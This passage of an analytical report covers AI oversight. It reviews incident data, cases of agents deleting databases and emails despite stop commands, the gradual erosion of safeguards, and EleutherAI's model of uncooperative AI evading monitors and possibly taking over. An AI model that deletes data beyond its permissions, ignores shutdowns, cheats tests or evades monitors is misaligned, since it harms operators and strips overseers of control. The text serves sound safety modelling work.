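| No timely intervention | 60 (8.6%) | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 (6.0%) | 25 (5.5%) | 17 (7.0%) |

Low autonomy means a person took part in each of the AI's contributions, as in a chat. High autonomy means the AI led the work. An incident can count in both rows because Wang and colleagues gave each incident every label that fit.

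The 6.0% is not the chance that an attempt to stop an AI fails. Calculating that chance would require a count of all attempts, including successful ones. But Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, so their data omits any stop that came early enough to prevent all harm. Many of the low-autonomy cases, such as a chatbot that kept making sexual advances after users objected, also have little to do with shutdown.

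The 22.3% covers only incidents that became public, and those with severe outcomes are probably overrepresented, so it isn't the share of all agent incidents in which people run out of time, either. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside from the two databases and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all. They therefore draw no conclusions about how common each failure is.

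The individual cases are more useful for a timeline model. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. In the example above, carrying out the decision takes at least five minutes, so deciding faster would have made no difference. Only a limit already in place, such as an account without permission to delete backups, could have prevented the loss.

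In another case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting emails in her inbox. She didn't need to escalate the problem or ask anyone's permission, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process there, she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. A model should include the chance that the first way of stopping an agent doesn't work and the time it takes to reach another. Operators can estimate both by running drills with the devices that staff will have with them at night.

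Some harm can also occur after a system has been successfully stopped. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road. In such cases, Th has to be the time of the last action that matters, even if its effects come hours later.

### Slow feedback and the erosion of safeguards

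Carlucci and colleagues doubt that a chain of events is the right model. They considered fault trees, event trees and bowties for studying coding agents inside an AI company, but decided against them. These methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts, so they can miss harm that arises when every part works as intended. They also need an identifiable starting event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

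The paper instead applies three methods from systems safety to a generic AI company, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents. One method identifies commands that are unsafe because of their timing. For example, staff may order an agent's shutdown too late to prevent harm because the decision procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. A timeline model already covers this case as Td + Tr > Th, and an event tree can cover it with a branch for late responses.

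Another method is to compare the powers that published safety policies grant. Carlucci and colleagues found that the policies name someone who can expand a model's internal use, but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may well have such a person without naming them publicly. If they don't, escalation could be slow, because staff wouldn't know whom to call.

The objection about gradual change is harder to answer. Over months, staff grant more exceptions to access rules, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. Suppose two barriers each fail 5% of the time in January and 15% in December. If they remain independent within each month, the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 2.25%, so a tree that uses January's numbers would underestimate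 December's risk by a factor of nine.

Delays can grow in the same way without anything breaking. Suppose one engineer confirms alarms and spends an average of half an hour on each. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of one an hour, and the time spent on each follows an exponential distribution, confirming one takes an average of an hour, including the wait. At 1.8 alarms an hour, it takes five hours because the queue is much longer, even though the engineer works just as fast.

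A modeller can make the delay for confirming an alarm depend on the number of alarms, and use a slower model with monthly steps to update the barriers' failure probabilities together. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. These records would show whether Tr was getting longer. Operators should also remeasure the monitors' performance after each model upgrade.

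A gradual loss of control still has no clear starting event. One option is to choose a measurable limit and start timing when the company crosses it, for instance in the first month when a typical shutdown takes longer than the fastest harm it is meant to prevent. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets managers act before an agent has done anything wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues' results can't replace the probabilities. Without operating data, they couldn't confirm that any of the changes they describe happens, and they deliberately didn't rank them by likelihood. Language models suggested some of the scenarios, so they call the results candidates rather than a complete list. A modeller can use them to look for missing branches and shared causes, then estimate how much each one matters from a company's own records.

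## EleutherAI's model of how detection changes as AI develops

Monitoring can also weaken because AI systems change. In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process, written mainly by David Johnston with substantial help from AI models. In EleutherAI's model, the share of misbehaviour that people can detect rises or falls from one generation of AI systems to the next, whereas in the bowtie model monitoring has a fixed chance of failure.

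The model covers only the labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour helps keep future systems open to oversight and correction, while uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee and more likely to produce successors like themselves. Cooperative labour can also produce uncooperative systems by accident, for example when developers reward a model for passing tests and it learns to cheat. EleutherAI calls this leakage and assumes uncooperative labour never accidentally produces cooperative systems.

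### The quantities and equations

These are the central values at the start. The letters b, s and e are amounts here, unlike in Bouke's model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q_u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 0.05 |
| q_c | Cooperative share, 1 − q_u | 0.95 |
| q_h | Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 |
| k_cu, k_hu | Leakage from cooperative AI labour and from human labour | 0.062 each |
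| k_uu | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| b | Coverage of misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed | 0.44 |
| s | Coverage of misbehaviour that they have fixed | 0.56 |
| e | Ways to fail that escape coverage | 1 |
| ρ | Rate at which documented problems get fixed | 1.27 |
| c_m | Productivity of work on monitoring | 0.99 |
| c_0 | New ways to fail that come with each unit of AI growth | 1.01 |
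| a_EM | Productivity of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 |
| a_AH | How good AI is at monitoring work, relative to people | 1 |
| δ | Share of intercepted labour that is lost, not redirected | 0.7 |
| γ | How fast new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

Together, b and s are the detect-and-fix coverage, which includes monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data, and has to keep up with e. Fixing known problems doesn't automatically cover new ones. For instance, Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original tests for blackmail by AI models, but a wider search through simulated deployments has found other concerning behaviour.

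The first set of equations gives the amounts produced at any moment:

- share of misbehaviour observed: O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)
- share fixed: O_fix = s / (b + s + e)
- uncooperative output before fixes: G = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u
- uncooperative output after fixes: F_u = (1 − O_fix) G
- total output: F = q_c + q_h + k_uu q_u − δ O_fix G
- new coverage: F_m = c_m (q_c + q_h / a_AH)
- new ways to fail: F_e = c_0 F + a_EM c_m q_u

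The last term of total output is the work that suppression destroys. An output filter discards the work it blocks, while retraining can make a misbehaving model cooperative.

The second set gives the rates of change, marked with a prime:

- q_u′ = γ (F_u/F − q_u)
- q_h′ = −q_h
- b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b
- s′ = ρb − s
- e′ = F_e/F − e

The uncooperative share moves towards the uncooperative share of new output. Human labour stays fixed, so it shrinks relative to AI labour. The final −b, −s and −e terms are similar, because the same stock of monitors or evasion methods covers a smaller part of the AI workforce as that workforce grows.

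These rates are per unit of AI growth, not per month. In one unit, AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. This takes about seven months in the central setting, where AI labour doubles every five months. Since every rate scales with the same growth, faster AI development moves the system along the same path in less calendar time.

### One time step

Take a step of 0.1 units, or roughly three weeks, in which AI labour grows by about 10%. The starting values give:

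| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O_fix | 0.56 / 2 | 0.28 |
| G | 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.062 × 5 + 0.05 | 0.419 |
| F_u | 0.72 × 0.419 | 0.302 |
| F | 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 | 5.918 |
| q_u′ | 1.75 × (0.302/5.918 − 0.05) | 0.0017 |
| e′ | 1.007 + 0.017 − 1 | 0.024 |

Both b′ and s′ are zero because EleutherAI sets c_m so that people document new problems exactly as fast as they fix old ones. After the step, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to 5.02%, while the observed share of misbehaviour falls from 50% to 49.9% and q_h falls from 5 to about 4.5.

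Almost nothing has changed except the human contribution, but that change alters the path later. At the start, uncooperative labour accounts for 5.1% of new output. With the other values unchanged, it would account for 6.3% if AI labour equalled human labour (q_h = 1), and 8.0% if there were no human labour. Leakage as a share of the labour that causes it is the same in all three cases. The increase comes from uncooperative labour reproducing itself, which matters little while people do most of the work.

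### Recovery, a stable level or takeover

Cooperative AI helps build monitors, so when a larger share of AI is uncooperative, monitoring coverage grows more slowly and deliberate evasion becomes more common. Developers then observe and fix a smaller share of misbehaviour, which lets the uncooperative share grow further.

In the central setting, this feedback is too weak to cause a takeover. The uncooperative share settles near 25%, where leakage raises it as fast as fixes lower it. Solving the equations at that point gives developers observing about 34% of misbehaviour, down from 50%. If the share reached 40%, it would fall back towards 25%. It would keep rising only from above about 93%, and EleutherAI doesn't consider the model informative at shares anywhere near that high. EleutherAI treats any share over 10% as high risk, but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

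The first six rows of the next table give EleutherAI's results for changing one input at a time. The last three come from solving its equations.

| Change to the central setting | Long-run uncooperative share |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 25% |
| Half as much leakage from AI labour | just under 10% |
| Self-propagation (k_uu) cut to 0.7 | about 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | just under 10% |
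| Fix rate six times as high | about 10% |
| Fix rate almost unlimited | about 8% |
| Monitoring and fix rate both doubled | about 8% |
| Self-propagation raised to 1.03 | about 35% |
| Self-propagation raised to 1.04 | 100% |

Fixing problems faster has diminishing returns because nobody can fix a problem before observing it. Doubling both the observation rate and the fix rate works as well as making the fix rate alone almost unlimited, so a developer with a large backlog of undetected problems would gain little from a bigger repair team.

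The bottom two rows are more worrying because a 4% advantage in self-propagation is enough for takeover, and no one can measure self-propagation to within 4%.

### What the random draws show

EleutherAI's Monte Carlo simulation drew seven uncertain inputs at random and rejected draws in which the observed share of misbehaviour was changing by more than ten percentage points a year. In 35% of the remaining paths, the uncooperative share ended below 10%.

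Many of the others failed faster than the central path, which takes more than five years after AI labour matches human labour to pass 20%. Among paths that ended above 20%, these are the times at which they first crossed that level:

| Failing paths | AI labour relative to human labour | Time after the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest tenth | about 1 | around that moment |
| Fastest quarter | up to about 2 | within about 5 months |
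| Median | about 10 | about 1.4 years |
| Slowest quarter | more than 200 | more than 3 years |

In the central setting, AI labour equals human labour about a year after the start, and nothing special happens in the model at that point. The calendar times depend on the assumption that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

The 35% depends heavily on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that people will keep control. The range for self-propagation is lopsided. Its central value is 1, but values are drawn evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so about 62% of them are above 1.04, the value that leads to takeover when every other input is at its central value. A range centred on 1 would have produced more paths that end well.

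Holding each input constant over time has the opposite effect. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary by 20%, the share of paths ending below 10% fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%. With 40% variation, it fell to between 20% and 27%. A bad period can lead to permanent loss of control, while a good one gives little lasting protection.

### Why good and bad paths look alike

Developers can measure only the misbehaviour they observe, which is the share of misbehaviour observed (O_obs) multiplied by the uncooperative share of AI labour (q_u). A reading of 2.5% could mean that 5% of labour is uncooperative and developers observe half of its misbehaviour, or that 8.3% is uncooperative and they observe 30%. In EleutherAI's extreme example, the reading is the same, but nearly 40% of labour is uncooperative and developers observe only 7% of misbehaviour. EleutherAI doesn't consider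 observation that poor plausible today.

The observed rate of misbehaviour usually rises when the true rate does. Uncooperative AI needs time to develop new ways to evade monitors, and its early efforts add little to the evasion that comes with larger and more complex systems. After a sudden jump in misbehaviour, the observed rate should therefore rise visibly, then fall as monitoring deteriorates. In the central setting, the observed rise understates the change but would be hard to miss, going from 2.5% to about 8.5% as the true rate goes from 5% to 25%.

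A sampled path passes a simple test if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI labour equals human labour. Of the paths that pass, 60% end well, compared with 29% of those that fail. When the same test is applied at the point where AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%. These percentages imply that about one path in five passes the first test, and that about two-thirds of the paths that end well fail it.

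A low observed rate doesn't prove that a path is safe, because for each sampled good path, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. If the monitors raise no false alarms, a high observed rate can prove that a path is unsafe, since an observed rate of 20% means the true rate is at least 20%.

Real readings may also show no clear trend. In Anthropic's automated audit in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

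### Retrospective audits

Developers could estimate how much misbehaviour their audits miss by testing old models again with newer audits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer audits a model in 2026, finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of its tasks, and stores the model. Newer audits of the same model on the same tasks find misbehaviour in 3.8% in 2027, 4.8% in 2028 and 5% in 2029. If later audits also find 5%, the 2026 audit probably caught about half of the misbehaviour.

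This would replace a guess about O_obs with a measurement, though the measurement would come three years late. A modeller could then compare that delay with how fast coverage is changing. EleutherAI recommends that developers keep old models, audit tools and records of the work the models did. Some of that work may be hard to reproduce, because the agents searched a web that has since changed.

A flat result is also ambiguous, because it could mean that audits have found nearly everything or that they have stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore wants to see new audits keep finding new problems in recent models while results for old models level off.

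EleutherAI's model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an unchanged AI model, and EleutherAI reports support for only this prediction. In successive model reports, Anthropic re-scores older models with newer versions of Petri, its open-source auditing tool, and their scores for "misaligned behaviour" tend to rise. This support is fairly weak because EleutherAI had AI models read the scores off bar charts, the model that judged the behaviour changed with every report, and the scores are ratings from 1 to 10, not rates of misbehaviour.

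More false alarms could also produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of tasks contain misbehaviour and two audits each catch half of it. If the newer audit also flags 2% of clean tasks, it flags 4.4% of all tasks instead of 2.5%, though it is no better at detection. People would need to check a sample of the flagged tasks before treating the increase as improved coverage. Audit tools can also show opposite trends. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Anthropic found this model more likely than its recent predecessors to say it was being tested, while Petri's results showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri's results were wrong.

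### How good the inputs are

AI models gathered most of the evidence for the inputs, and people made the final judgements. The central estimate for observed misbehaviour, 2.5%, is a compromise between two sources. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8% of responses from an older model and 1.6% of those from a newer one, mostly in work unrelated to AI development. Google DeepMind's Gram audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in well under 1% when the scenarios were more realistic.

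The evidence for the other inputs is weaker:

- Observed share: monitors in artificial tests caught between about 30% and 90% of agents with a hidden side task, so 50% is a guess within a wide range.
- Fix rate: Petri scores in five Anthropic reports imply that a known problem halves in about four months.
- Leakage: EleutherAI calculates it by assuming that today's uncooperative share is in balance, and then assumes that AI labour leaks as much as human labour.
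- Evasion: EleutherAI has no strong reason for choosing 2 over 10.

EleutherAI's formula gives a leakage estimate of 0.061 if the uncooperative share is steady. If the share is instead falling by 22% per unit of AI growth, as the OpenAI figures might suggest, the estimate is 0.052 and the long-run share settles near 19%, which is lower than 25% but still almost twice the high-risk line.

By far the biggest problem is how EleutherAI handles self-propagation. It defines uncooperative behaviour as behaviour that a sufficiently mature audit would flag and that also tends to instil the same behaviour in successors, but its data measure only whether an audit would flag it. An agent that cheats on a coding task today usually does nothing to make the next model cheat, yet EleutherAI counts the cheating as if it did. EleutherAI justifies this by saying it expects misbehaviour to become better at spreading,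 but admits that the method is crude. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%, far below the high-risk line, so this assumption affects the result more than tripling monitoring does.

Evidence that AI systems can spread harmful behaviour is growing, but it doesn't give a rate. EleutherAI relies on a 2025 British government test in which models could not yet copy themselves unaided in realistic conditions. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to infect machines and runs on their hardware. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that some agents in the Hugging Face case gave up their remaining computing resources to collect information for others. Both can help harmful behaviour spread, but neither changes how developers train the next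 model. EleutherAI's shorter explainer, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, says the most important thing to understand is the point at which misbehaviour no longer needs human help.

The model also omits people's responses to rising misbehaviour, such as developers spending more on safety or slowing down, which makes it too pessimistic. It leaves out attacks by large uncooperative groups on cooperative ones, which makes it too optimistic. Because of these two omissions, its results at high shares mean little. The model also excludes the gradual erosion of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

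### From coverage to a detection delay

The model describes generations of AI systems, so it can't show whether an engineer will stop an agent within six hours. But most incidents are short compared with the model's seven-month time unit, so an analyst can treat coverage as constant during an incident and update it for each new generation.

One way to do this is to add a branch at the start of the incident model. Some misbehaviour never causes harm because developers have already fixed it or a filter blocks it. For the rest, the time to detection, Td, depends on whether monitors recognise that kind of behaviour. The next table uses the delays from the first example (averages of 12 hours to detection and 24 hours to irreversible harm, with a six-hour shutdown) and a made-up average of 30 days to find unrecognised behaviour.

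| Type of misbehaviour | Share today | Share at the long-run level | Chance of preventing irreversible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed or blocked | 28% | 19% | 100% |
| Recognised but not blocked | 22% | 15% | 52% |
| Not recognised | 50% | 66% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 41% today, 28% at the long-run level |

The chance of preventing irreversible harm would fall by almost a third, even with the monitors and engineers working as fast as before. There would also be about five times as much misbehaviour.

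These percentages are probably too high for live monitoring. EleutherAI's coverage includes behaviour found only in later audits, which is too late to stop a run. For example, OpenAI found the access to the Medicare portal by searching its logs. The percentages also depend on the monitors being switched on. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). When monitors are off, behaviour they would have recognised belongs in the "not recognised" row, and today's 41% falls to 30% even if every fix still works.
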